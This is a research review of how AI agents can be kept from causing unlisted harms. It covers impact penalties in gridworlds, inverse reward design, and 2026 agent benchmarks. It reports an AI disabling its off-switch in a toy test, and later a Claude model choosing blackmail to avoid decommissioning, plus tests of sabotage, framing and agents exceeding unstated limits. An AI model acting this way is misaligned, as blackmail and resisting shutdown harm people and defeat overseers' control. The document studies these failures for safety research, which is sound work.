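They call the current practice of collecting preferences "flawed from the start", which seems too strong. Forced choices do the most damage when the AI is overconfident, and an AI that kept track of its uncertainty could often still benefit from asking. The damage also depends on the subject. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that learning a reward function suits only narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against each other. People are willing to weigh toxicity against survival, but not consent against speed.

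Data about choices may be the wrong way to teach limits of that kind. If people never trade consent for speed, no finite set of choices can show the AI whether consent has absolute priority or just a very large weight, and a large weight could fail in the same way as the penalty on conscription. Benavoli and colleagues discuss this problem for the order to shut down. An AI that does more and more tasks could eventually expect the benefit of finishing them to outweigh any fixed penalty for ignoring the order. An AI may also learn the wrong lesson if its data leave out the circumstances. An AI trained on ethics board decisions where most trials rightly continued would learn that people prefer trials to continue if it couldn't see why the board stopped the others.

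Like Herd, they would build in the priority and have the AI learn everything else. The AI first compares options by whether they obey the order, and considers other benefits only when choosing among those that do. People can state this priority in a sentence, and no amount of data about their choices could replace it.

Absolute rules work best when they are clear and easy to obey. An absolute rule against killing anyone might forbid the AI to drive a car, and it would forbid early cancer trials. A rule to stop the trial when the board says so avoids this problem, as long as doctors have arranged for patients to come off the drug safely. A rule requiring consent is somewhere in between, because the AI still has to judge what counts as agreeing.

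## Experiments in simulated worlds

In most of the formal results, somebody has already listed everything that matters. Other researchers have run experiments that deliberately leave the list incomplete. They put an agent in a simulated world and reward it for one task, and the agent works out how to earn the most reward. They also keep a score, hidden from the agent, that falls if it damages something the reward leaves out. Most of these worlds look like very simple video games, in which the agent moves one square at a time around a small board of walls and objects.

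### The vase on the conveyor belt

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from two errands. An agent crossing a room may break a vase that stands in its way, and an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. To discourage the first kind of damage without preventing the second, they subtract an impact penalty from the reward, so that at each step the agent receives

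$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}) .$$

Here $r$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The baseline $s'$ is the state the designers compare the world to, $d$ measures how far the world has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that change is penalized. With a suitable $\beta$, the penalty is larger than the benefit of saving a few steps by walking through the vase, but smaller than the value of an omelette.

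The obvious baseline for the penalty is the world as the agent found it. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent's task is to reach a marked square, which it can do just as fast without touching the dish. With most versions of the penalty, the agent took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating the sushi, which would have been an irreversible change. On a scale from 0 for the bad behaviour to 1 for the best, these agents scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

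Designers can instead compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had never acted, much as Armstrong and Levinstein proposed. This fixed the sushi problem but caused a different one in another simulated world, where a vase on a moving belt will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off. With most versions of the penalty, it took the vase off, collected the points and put the vase back on the belt to break.

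The agent undoes the rescue because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Suppose each step of deviation loses the agent one point. If it rescues the vase with 18 steps left and leaves it alone, it ends with 32 points, but if it restores the expected outcome after three steps, it ends with 47. Agents that undid the rescue scored 0 on the hidden scale, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.98. Similarly, a cured patient would have died if the AI had done nothing, so the penalty would give the AI a reason to undo the cure.

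*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it safe, so the agent gets no penalty for leaving it there and would get one for putting it back. The designers also have to simulate what happens next, because a vase that the agent has just put on the belt hasn't broken yet. Krakovna and colleagues built a version that does this, and every penalty they tried with it passed the vase test.

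This baseline works only if doing nothing is a sensible default. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash and the coffee in it would spill anyway, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. They suggest using "follow the road" as the baseline, but say that such defaults are hard to define without knowing the task. Medicine has a similar problem, since a patient halfway through treatment may die if treatment stops. But medicine already has a default in standard care, which is written down for most cancers.

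### Keeping other goals possible

Designers also have to choose how to measure a change. One simple measure is whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues tested this measure with a box that blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, and a slightly longer route pushes it sideways. The agent can't restore the exact starting position on either route, because it ends up on the other side of the box. It gets the full penalty both ways, so it takes the shortest route and scores 0.

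Their own measure, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to all possible states:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big) .$$

$S$ is the set of all states, and $R(x; y)$ is how easily the agent can get from $x$ to $y$, from 0 if it can't to 1 if it is already there. Once the box is in the corner, the agent can't reach any state where the box is elsewhere, so the penalty is larger for pushing the box into the corner than for pushing it sideways. Agents with this penalty took the longer route and scored close to 1.

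Relative reachability penalizes an agent according to the fraction of possible states it puts out of reach, which isn't how people count losses. Suppose a room has ten vases, each either whole or broken, which makes 1,024 arrangements. Breaking the first vase puts half of them out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking the second adds 0.25, and breaking the tenth adds only about 0.001, so an agent that had broken nine would have almost no reason to spare the last. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people care about and learning the weights from human feedback, but then the penalty would need preference data after all.

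Turner and colleagues measure changes in what the agent could achieve if it had other goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), generates a set of reward functions at random and penalises the agent for changing how well it could do on them:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)} .$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is how well the agent could do on random goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The random goals contain no information about what people want, but they work because damage tends to get in the way of many goals at once. For example, breaking a machine hinders almost any plan that involves it.

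Turner and colleagues tested this in five small worlds:

| What the agent should avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person who is pacing | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling its own off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescuing a vase and putting it back on the belt | Passes | Fails | Passes |
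| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Relative reachability failed on the vase because this version used a baseline in which the agent does nothing from the start. It failed on the off-switch because it penalises only losses, and an agent that avoids being switched off loses nothing. AUP also penalises gains, so it penalises an agent for disabling its off-switch, which would let the agent pursue goals it otherwise couldn't. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used their baseline and also penalised gains.

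Penalising gains in the AI's abilities would help against Soares's spreading laboratories, because a laboratory lets an AI pursue many goals. The AI would also be penalised for acquiring the one sequencing machine it needed. A secret experiment on patients might incur very little penalty if it did them no physical harm and left the AI about as able as before to do everything else. People object to such an experiment because nobody agreed to it, and a penalty based on the AI's abilities doesn't measure whether anyone agreed.

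### SafeLife

The small worlds have only dozens of states. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, built a much larger one on Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells. A dead cell comes to life if it has exactly three live neighbours, and a live cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three. One careless move can therefore set off changes across the board. The agent earns points for removing red cells or for building patterns in blue squares. Fragile green patterns lie in between and do not affect the reward. Some boards also have spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

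Wainwright and Eckersley tried a simple penalty for every cell that differs from its starting state. They tested each agent ten times on each of 100 boards per task. In these results, damage runs from 0 for none to 1 for the most possible:

| Task | Share of task done, without and with penalty | Damage to green patterns, without and with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Building | 48%, 42% | 0.35, 0.21 |
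| Removing | 76%, 70% | 0.27, 0.19 |
| Building, with spawners | 48%, 29% | 0.27, 0.23 |
| Removing, with spawners | 76%, 29% | 0.28, 0.10 |

On the still boards, the penalty reduced damage moderately and performance slightly. It worked much worse on boards that change by themselves. With a penalty half as strong, agents removing red cells among spawners still completed 70% of the task, but their disturbance of the yellow patterns rose from 0.09 to 0.91. As in the sushi restaurant, the penalty gave them a reason to stop new cells from appearing. In a separate task where agents only had to find the exit, a very mild penalty cut their success rate from 64% to about 7% without making them any safer.

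Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife with a single random goal. The agent first explored for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number. The random goal was to make that number large. On a task that involved building among spawners, the agent earned 111% of the reward of an agent with no penalty and caused 39% of the side effects. On an easier building task, it also earned more and caused 28% of the side effects. On a removal task, it earned the same reward but still caused three quarters of the side effects. On a building task with more green cells, it earned less and caused 63% of the side effects.

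A penalty can't raise the reward of an agent that already plays perfectly, but these agents were still learning, and the penalty may have helped them learn. So I'm wary of concluding that agents can be made safer without losing reward.

Turner and colleagues also tested the agents on the same boards they had trained on, usually eight at a time, and side effects tended to increase with the number of boards. They could not explain why a single random goal worked well in SafeLife while larger sets did poorly, although about five had been needed in the small crate world.

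### Lava that nobody mentioned

Impact penalties are meant to compensate for an incomplete goal without learning more about people. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) try to get more information from the goal itself. They treat a written reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted, an idea Jeon and colleagues later included in their general formula. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues also ask which situations the designer had in mind.

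In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target. She expects it to meet only dirt and grass, so in one version she gives it 1 point for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The robot then has to cross a map that is 5% lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that Alice chose a reward that works well in the world she was picturing:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, V(\tilde w;\, w^*, \tilde M)\big) .$$

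The designer wrote the reward $\tilde w$ for the world she pictured, $\tilde M$, and $w^*$ is what she really wants. $V$ measures how well a robot following $\tilde w$ would do in $\tilde M$, judged by $w^*$, and $\beta$ measures how good she is at writing rewards. Since $\tilde M$ contains no lava, $V$ is the same whether she hates lava or loves it. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from her reward, and it can infer this.

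Uncertainty keeps the robot out of the lava only if the robot also plans cautiously. Suppose a shortcut across the lava saves 3 points, and the robot considers it equally likely that crossing the lava will lose it 5 points, have no effect or earn it 5. These outcomes average to zero, so a robot that goes by the average will take the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst of the reward functions it considers possible, and it goes around the lava.

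In the tests, this robot entered lava much less often than one that took Alice's reward literally. It also did well in a harder version where it had no category for lava, only 50 sensor readings for each square. It did worse when Alice's reward depended on a classifier that had categories only for dirt, grass and targets. In that case, the robot had to infer from the raw readings a reward that would explain the behaviour Alice wanted, and estimate how uncertain that reward was.

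An AI reasoning this way would treat the maximum tolerated dose as evidence about chemotherapy and wouldn't assume it applied to a new kind of drug.

The drawback is that the robot avoids everything unfamiliar, even a giant pot of gold, in an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. This is a serious fault in an AI meant to find new cures. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will have to ask the designer follow-up questions, and it can at least use its uncertainty to choose them. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method by letting the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments, from which the robot infers what she wants overall. For the cancer programme, doctors could write one set of instructions for chemotherapy and another for vaccines, without finding a rule that fits both.

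### What a room reveals

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, use evidence that people leave behind without meaning to. A robot arrives in a room where Alice has been walking about, and an unbroken vase stands in the middle. She has told it to go to the purple door and hasn't mentioned the vase. The robot considers everything she might have done before it arrived, and looks for preferences $\theta$ that make the present state $s_0$ likely:

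$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau \text{ ending in } s_0} P(\tau \mid \theta) ,$$

where each $\tau$ is a possible history of the room. Suppose someone who didn't care about the vase would have broken it by now with a probability of 80%, and someone who did care with a probability of 5%. If the robot starts out undecided, the intact vase raises its confidence that Alice cares from 50% to about 83%. It adds what it has learned to the stated reward and walks round the vase.

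A harder test used a toy train that breaks if the robot steps on it. A robot with a simple penalty for change immediately broke the train to stop it from moving, while the robot that reasoned about Alice left the train alone.

In another world, the train stops unless somebody puts in a fresh battery. The robot saw that one battery was gone and the train was running, inferred that Alice wanted it running, and put in the other battery, although she had told it only to go to the door. Impact penalties failed this test because using up a battery is irreversible. The robot also picked apples without instructions after seeing two in a basket. Shah and colleagues doubt this is always desirable, since the robot might do a task it inferred instead of the one it was given.

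The method failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot learned nothing about her preference and broke the vase. Oddly, the robot avoided breaking the vase when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered routes that went through the vase.

For the cancer programme, this suggests that the world contains good evidence about some limits and hardly any about others. Signed consent forms are informative because researchers could have saved time by skipping them. Nobody has been able to cover the biosphere with laboratories, so the absence of such laboratories is weak evidence of whether people would mind them. Shah and colleagues make a similar point about oxygen, which people need in the atmosphere but didn't put there.

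In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues scaled the method up to simulated robots with moving joints. From one snapshot of a cheetah-like robot running forwards, their agent learned to run with a score of 4,591, compared with 13,236 for an agent trained on the true reward. A much simpler method, in which the agent just tried to stay close to the snapshot, scored 6,466. The full method was better at subtler skills. With it, the agent learned from a single snapshot to balance on the front leg, though it sometimes fell over. Lindner and colleagues found it hard to train the models that reconstruct the past. They also point out that a real environment results from many people's actions, while their method assumes that only one person acted.

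### The hidden score

By 2026, researchers were adapting some of these ideas to agents built on language models. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) keep the form of the AUP penalty but replace the random goals with the scores of several overseers, and they adjust the penalty's strength according to how often the agent does harm. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) still uses the central idea of inverse reward design, modeling a stated reward as an imperfect version of a true one that the agent doesn't know.

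Newer tests also measure damage differently. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) has 201 tasks and counts any change the user didn't authorise as damage, whatever its size. This is closer to how people think about consent, but somebody has to specify what the user has authorised for each task. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) measures harm as the share of a fixed set of later events that fail because of the state the agent left behind. This resembles AUP, except that the test's designers choose the events.

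In all of these experiments, the designers know what counts as harm because they wrote the test. Some of them also used that knowledge to set the strength of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of $\beta$ in each world and kept the one with the best hidden score, so the agent benefited from a score it never saw. People running a real cancer programme would have no such score and would have to guess how strong the penalty should be.

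To get round this, Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a penalty so strong that the agent does nothing, then weakening it until the agent becomes useful. This worked in their small worlds, but the SafeLife results are less encouraging. On the removal task with spawners, agents under the strongest of the simple penalties did 1% of the task and almost no damage. When the penalty was weakened by one setting, they did 29% of the task, but damage to the green patterns had already reached 0.10, which people watching only the task could not have known.

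Wainwright and Eckersley took more care than most to keep their test's definition of harm out of the training. They ruled out any training penalty that singles out green cells, since a good score from an agent trained on that definition would prove nothing. But they still decided that green patterns were what mattered. *LatentRiskBench* (2026), a test for agents in business software, similarly acknowledges that its difficulty is partly a product of its design. An agent can get a perfect score on any of these tests while ruining something the test's designers never thought to measure.

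## Experiments with language models

The agents in the simulated worlds had no information about whether people mind broken vases. A language model starts with much more, because it is trained on text in which people say what they want, complain about how others treated them and argue over what the law should allow. It may therefore have information about harms that nobody remembered to list. It may not act on that information, however, and most of the recent experiments study how models act.

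### What the models know

In 2023, people could ask OpenAI's GPT-4 whether an action was acceptable and usually get a sensible answer. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that researchers at MIRI should therefore consider alignment somewhat easier than they had before. They had often described value identification, the problem of giving an AI a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones, as a serious difficulty. Yudkowsky's example was a genie that is asked to get someone's mother further from the centre of a burning building and does so by throwing her out of it. Soares used the broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room. Barnett didn't expect the next few generations of AI to make mistakes like these.

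Barnett claimed that GPT-4 both understood human values and openly gave judgments about them that were nearly as good as an ordinary person's. A model that only understood those values might lie about them or stay silent. He also said that GPT-4 generally did what its users meant rather than what they literally said. He thought that people would soon be able to ask such a model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as an adequate value function, though they would still have to get an AI to care about maximising it.

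Barnett relied on everyday experience with GPT-4 rather than measurement, though he offered to bet on the near future. If he was right, the cancer programme could have something like Drexler's approval model with little extra work. An ordinary person's judgment is good enough to rule out kidnapping. But ordinary people disagree about how much nerve damage is worth an extra month of life, so it is less clear what it would mean for a model to match their judgment on that question.

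Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, studied why people disagree when they judge a model's answers. They had annotators rejudge a sample of pairs from a widely used Anthropic dataset, in which people had marked one of two answers as better. Where the annotators agreed least, 37% of the disagreement came from different thresholds for how bad something was, 29% from different criteria and 28% from subjective questions, which leaves very little for plain mistakes. In other pairs, the annotators agreed that both answers were bad, often because both gave harmful advice. The original labelers couldn't record that and had to pick one, the kind of forced choice that Benavoli and colleagues criticised.

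These were ordinary chats, and the percentages would be different for cancer drugs. But patients probably also have different thresholds when they judge a drug's toxicity. There is then no single human judgment for a model to predict, though it can predict that people will differ, which is a reason to ask the particular patient.

### Knowing a value and acting on it

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had not thought at any point since 1996 that it would be hard to get a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. Soares also remembered MIRI's side saying that of course an AI could learn about human values from Wikipedia and from watching some humans, but "the hard bit is in making it care".

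An AI's predictive model is distinct from its preferences. The AI uses the model to predict what will happen, including what people will say about it, while its preferences determine what it does. An embezzling accountant knows the rules of bookkeeping at least as well as an honest one, and needs to know them to avoid getting caught. Likewise, an AI that wanted to conscript patients would do it better if it could predict which of them would object, and to whom.

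*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a report on how Anthropic changed the training of its Claude models, gives a clear example of a model that could identify blackmail as wrong but chose it anyway. In a fictional test, a model with orders to serve American interests handles a company's email. It learns that an employee called Kyle is about to decommission it and that he is having an affair. In one transcript, the model writes that "using personal information as leverage could be considered blackmail" and that the stakes are high, then decides to use the affair against him.

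Barnett hadn't denied any of this, since he never said that GPT-4 cared about human values. He and Yudkowsky still disagreed about whether having a usable description of those values makes it easier to get an AI to care about them. Yudkowsky said that getting anything into an AI's preferences is difficult and error-prone, and that complex values make it worse because there is much more to get right. In a commenter's summary of Barnett's view, which Barnett accepted as reasonable, designers now have a very short message that points to roughly human values, because they can write a program that calls GPT and asks it what's good.

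Another commenter thought what mattered was how complex a goal is for an AI that already has a model of the world. Let $K(V)$ be the length of the shortest program that computes human values $V$, and $K(V \mid M)$ the length of the shortest program that can also use the AI's world model $M$. If $M$ already contains the right concept, the program only has to identify it, which takes about 20 bits if there are a million concepts to choose from. So $K(V \mid M)$ could be tiny even though $K(V)$ is huge.

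Training rewards behaviour rather than picking out concepts by number, and several concepts can lead to the same behaviour. "What the patient wants", "what the patient signed" and "what the reviewer will mark as good" agree in nearly every training example, but they differ when a doctor has misled the patient and the reviewer doesn't know. The commenter therefore thought the open question was which of the goals that do well in training is simplest.

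One reply on MIRI's side was that a program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers what's good would also be very short, and nobody thinks it would solve alignment. Others answered that a stranger on the phone would be slower than the AI and wouldn't know the context, while a language model can be part of the same system and have access to all its information. This matters in a cancer programme, where an ethics board couldn't follow every step but a model could. The model's advice helps only if the part of the system that makes plans follows it.

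Yudkowsky also doubted that ordinary text teaches the concepts that designers most need. He would want an AI to value properties such as low impact and corrigibility (accepting correction and shutdown). He said these values aren't in the training data because humans don't have them. Someone replied that humans do write about them, and that corrigibility is mostly an elaboration of continuing to do what certain people say. Hospital staff defer to boards and protocols every day, so the training data must contain many examples of something close to it.

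Vojta Kovarik agrees with MIRI that predicting preferences was never the problem, but he thinks current models do care about people's preferences. He thinks the hard part is making powerful AIs care robustly. They must have no conflicting goals, apply the right values in new situations, and keep those values when someone optimises the system much harder. He would be more optimistic if developers could make models resist jailbreaks without extra filters on inputs and outputs.

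Kovarik's version is the easiest to test. Researchers can put a model in a situation where misconduct would help it reach its goal, and count how often it behaves well.

### How much teaching it takes

The first models that reliably followed instructions needed little deliberate preference data. For InstructGPT, in 2022, OpenAI collected demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and people's rankings of answers to about 33,000. *LIMA* (2023) described a competent assistant made by training an existing language model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. It concluded that a model learns almost all its knowledge from ordinary text, and that the examples mainly teach it how to answer. The examples were not enough to make the model reliably safe, however. Only 13 of them were about safety, and the model answered 80% of 30 sensitive prompts safely, including just six of the ten with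 a malicious purpose.

Jacob Hilton, an alignment researcher, has asked how much such data developers will need in the long run. He suggested treating the choice of the right goal as a problem of data quality, where the goal is right if the data always favour good behaviour over bad. Most people worry about judgments that are too hard for humans to make, but Hilton also worried about mundane errors, since even a perfect method of supervising an AI will fail if people apply it wrongly. How to prevent such errors depends on the amount of data. A group of doctors and patients could argue over each of a thousand judgments, but not over each of ten million.

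Hilton expected developers in practice to collect a lot of rough data and a little careful data, so the question becomes which mixtures are likely to produce an aligned AI, and he didn't claim to know the answer. He and one respondent both suspected that not much data would be needed in the end, and the respondent hoped for less than a few hundred hours of human feedback. At two minutes per judgment, 300 hours would give 9,000 judgments, fewer than OpenAI used for InstructGPT. But the respondent also thought that data quality was the wrong way to frame the problem. Perfect data about familiar situations can still produce an AI that goes wrong in unfamiliar ones, and designers can't add good generalisation afterwards.

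Kutasov and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on that point. They used three tests with fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. One version of the sabotage test is set in cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

Researchers first tried to fix the problem by training on similar cases. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which it had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it, and kept only the responses in which it resisted. Then they tried responses that also explained why it resisted. Finally, they tried conversations in which the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. In these, the user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight.

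| Training added | Amount of text | Misconduct on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in similar cases | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Resisting and giving ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advising users on their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Ten thousand examples of good behaviour in nearly the same situation had surprisingly little effect. Adding the reasons for that behaviour helped far more. The advice conversations worked as well as the largest set of similar cases with one twenty-eighth as much text, even though the model never had to act in any of them.

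Training on advice also carried over better to other situations. On an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which looks for many kinds of misconduct, the model trained on advice did best overall, while training on cases like the three tests brought no improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, a problem Anthropic would have missed if it had looked only at the blackmail test.

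People wrote a constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and Claude wrote the three million tokens (a little over two million words). It invented the dilemmas, drafted the advice and then rewrote the advice with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Without the rewriting, the rate of misconduct was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. The model already knew enough about people to apply the principles they gave it. This is good evidence for Byrnes's point that an AI can need to know a great deal while people have to supply only a little.

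Anthropic also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. In one experiment, training on a large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though few of the stories involved blackmail and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Kutasov and colleagues found that the models that could recall the constitution best also tended to blackmail least. Knowing the constitution and acting on it therefore seem connected, though more training text may have improved both without one causing the other. In further experiments, the benefit persisted through reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model gets rewards for its behaviour.

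There are some reasons for caution. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of its good conduct depended on playing the character of Claude. Even Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encouraged cheating, and they can't rule out serious misconduct in situations they haven't tested. A programme with several thousand agents might present a thousand such temptations in a year, and a 1% rate would then mean about ten acts of sabotage or blackmail.

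Most of the experiments used models from Anthropic's smaller Sonnet and Haiku classes. Kutasov and colleagues say the methods could become less effective as models grow more capable, although they have seen no sign of this yet. Learning a principle from a good document therefore doesn't guarantee that an AI will apply it in a new kind of trial.

### Whether the models ask

An AI working on cancer would face incomplete instructions far more often than a temptation to blackmail someone, and it would have to notice what was missing and decide whether to ask.

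Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested separately whether models recognise ambiguous questions and whether they ask for clarification. They gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 had more than one reasonable meaning, such as who played Annie, which could refer to any of several films. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When simply given the questions, the models nearly always answered, and even the model that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. Giving the models relevant passages from Wikipedia made them ask even less.

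The gap is real, but the models' knowledge is weaker than those figures suggest. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, and a model that called every question ambiguous would have recognised 100% of the ambiguous ones. The models are also old, the newest being GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5. Su and Cardie attribute the gap to training that rewards responses people find helpful, since an answer usually looks more helpful than a question.

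Newer agents ask questions a little more often. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested three agents that search the literature and write long reports. They first studied how researchers had reworded questions after a disappointing answer, and found that the original wording often lacked scope, precise terms or criteria for a good answer. Then they removed the same kinds of information from published test questions, many of them medical.

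When all three were removed from one set of questions, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification 18% of the time, stated an assumption 8% of the time and otherwise continued as if nothing were missing. The two specialised research agents asked at most about 1% of the time. When only the scope was missing, no agent asked more than 2% of the time. Scores for how well the reports met the original need fell by 60% to 65%.

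One question was about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients who bleed after having their tonsils out. When the question didn't mention tonsils, one agent wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved. A doctor might not notice that such an answer addressed the wrong question, because across the experiment the agents' citations supported their claims about as well as before.

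Stating an assumption didn't help much. In three of the four conditions, reports with a stated assumption lost more quality than reports by agents that noticed no gap. Wen and colleagues suggest this is because agents mainly notice the worst gaps, where guessing is least likely to work. Stated assumptions still let the reader see what went wrong.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that take actions on a computer instead of only writing a research report. Its 48 tasks included setting access permissions and compiling a sales report. Each task had complete instructions, plus versions in which the goal, the context or the limits were missing or unclear. The limits included which data the agent could open and what needed approval. The study combined five models with four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work.

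| What the instructions lacked | Finished the task | Kept to the limits | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Clear limits | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Any stated limits | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Leaving the limits out of a task specification is more dangerous than leaving out the goal, and easier to overlook. An agent that doesn't know the limits finishes just as often as one that does, so its user may discover the problem much later or never. When the goal is missing, the agent usually fails to finish, and the user finds out.

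The agents don't deserve all the blame for this. Not one of 2,880 runs finished the task within the unstated limits, which suggests that common sense wasn't enough to work them out. A new employee might also open a file that nobody had said was private. Some limits on a cancer trial are much easier to guess, since every medical ethics textbook discusses consent. Others, such as a hospital's rule about which records researchers may link, are more like the ones in the test. The first row is encouraging because agents kept to the limits almost every time when the instructions stated them, so a few sentences from people made a large difference.

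The agents rarely asked about limits. They mostly asked about things that stopped them from working, and they could keep working without knowing a limit. Huang and colleagues didn't answer the agents' questions, but estimated the effect of answering by substituting results from runs with complete instructions. By this estimate, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% where the goal was missing, and from zero to 3.2% where the limits were missing.

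How often agents asked also depended on the harness. They asked in 26.6% of the incomplete cases in one harness and in about 10% in the other three. The choice of model made less difference. Designers may therefore be able to get an AI to ask more often without teaching it more about people.

The earlier calculation of when to ask shows that an AI should be more willing to ask when a mistake would do more damage. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested whether coding agents do this, using 69 tasks based on real incidents and known hazards in running software, such as deleting old branches of a code repository or restarting a service. Each task had 32 versions of the instruction, which varied in how clearly they stated the action, how clearly they identified its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to systems other people relied on.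 The environment and the correct action stayed the same across a task's versions. A program compared the state of the system before and after, so no human or AI had to judge the result.

The agents changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required in 56% to 68% of the runs where they acted, depending on the agent. Vague references to the target, such as "the old one" when there were several, caused most of the wrong choices. The agents were barely less likely to act when there were signs that a mistake would be widespread and irreversible.

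Those rates are probably higher than they would be in daily use, since 30 of the 32 versions left the action or the target at least partly unclear, and the researchers had switched off the usual requests for permission. The weak response to the stakes is more worrying, because an agent gains nothing from recognising a dangerous situation if it acts as readily there as in a safe one. In the cancer programme, such an agent would guess which patients "the old protocol" applied to as readily as it would guess which spreadsheet to archive.

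Developers can train agents to ask for clarification when instructions are vague. An agent trained with the method in *CLEAT* (2026) did so for 85.6% of vague instructions, the highest rate among the methods compared. Across both vague and clear instructions, it was right about whether to ask 84% of the time. *LHAW* (2026) gives agents a tool for questioning the user during long tasks and varies how burdensome they think a question is. According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), a test called HiL-Bench penalises agents both for asking too much and for failing to ask when they should. That seems right, since an agent could otherwise get full marks by asking about everything.

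### Plans that nobody has judged

All of these tests have an answer key. Huang and colleagues had the complete instructions, and Ji and colleagues wrote down the safe action for each task before any agent saw it. An answer key works here because people agree about which server the agent should have restarted, once reminded what the user wanted.

A new cancer treatment might raise a question people have no opinion on yet. Suppose an AI designs a harmless virus that destroys early tumours and spreads from the patient to her family, who would probably benefit too. The family hasn't consented, but people routinely catch viruses from each other without consenting. A model could predict people's first reactions. Their view after several years of argument might be quite different, and researchers can't put that later view in a test's answer key.

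Researchers could partly test a model's predictions of human preferences against past cases. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in 1978. Researchers could train a model only on text from before then, describe the procedure to it, and compare its predictions with what people came to accept. They could do the same for organ transplants and for trials that deliberately infect volunteers. If the model predicted only people's first reactions, an AI that relied on it would be too cautious about some treatments and too bold about others.

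The tests are also short. Huang and colleagues stopped each run after five minutes, and Wen and colleagues allowed at most 15 tool uses. An agent that orders one more laboratory than it needs each month for five years would pass any test of that length. Nearly all the gaps concerned what the user wanted rather than what would bother the neighbours.

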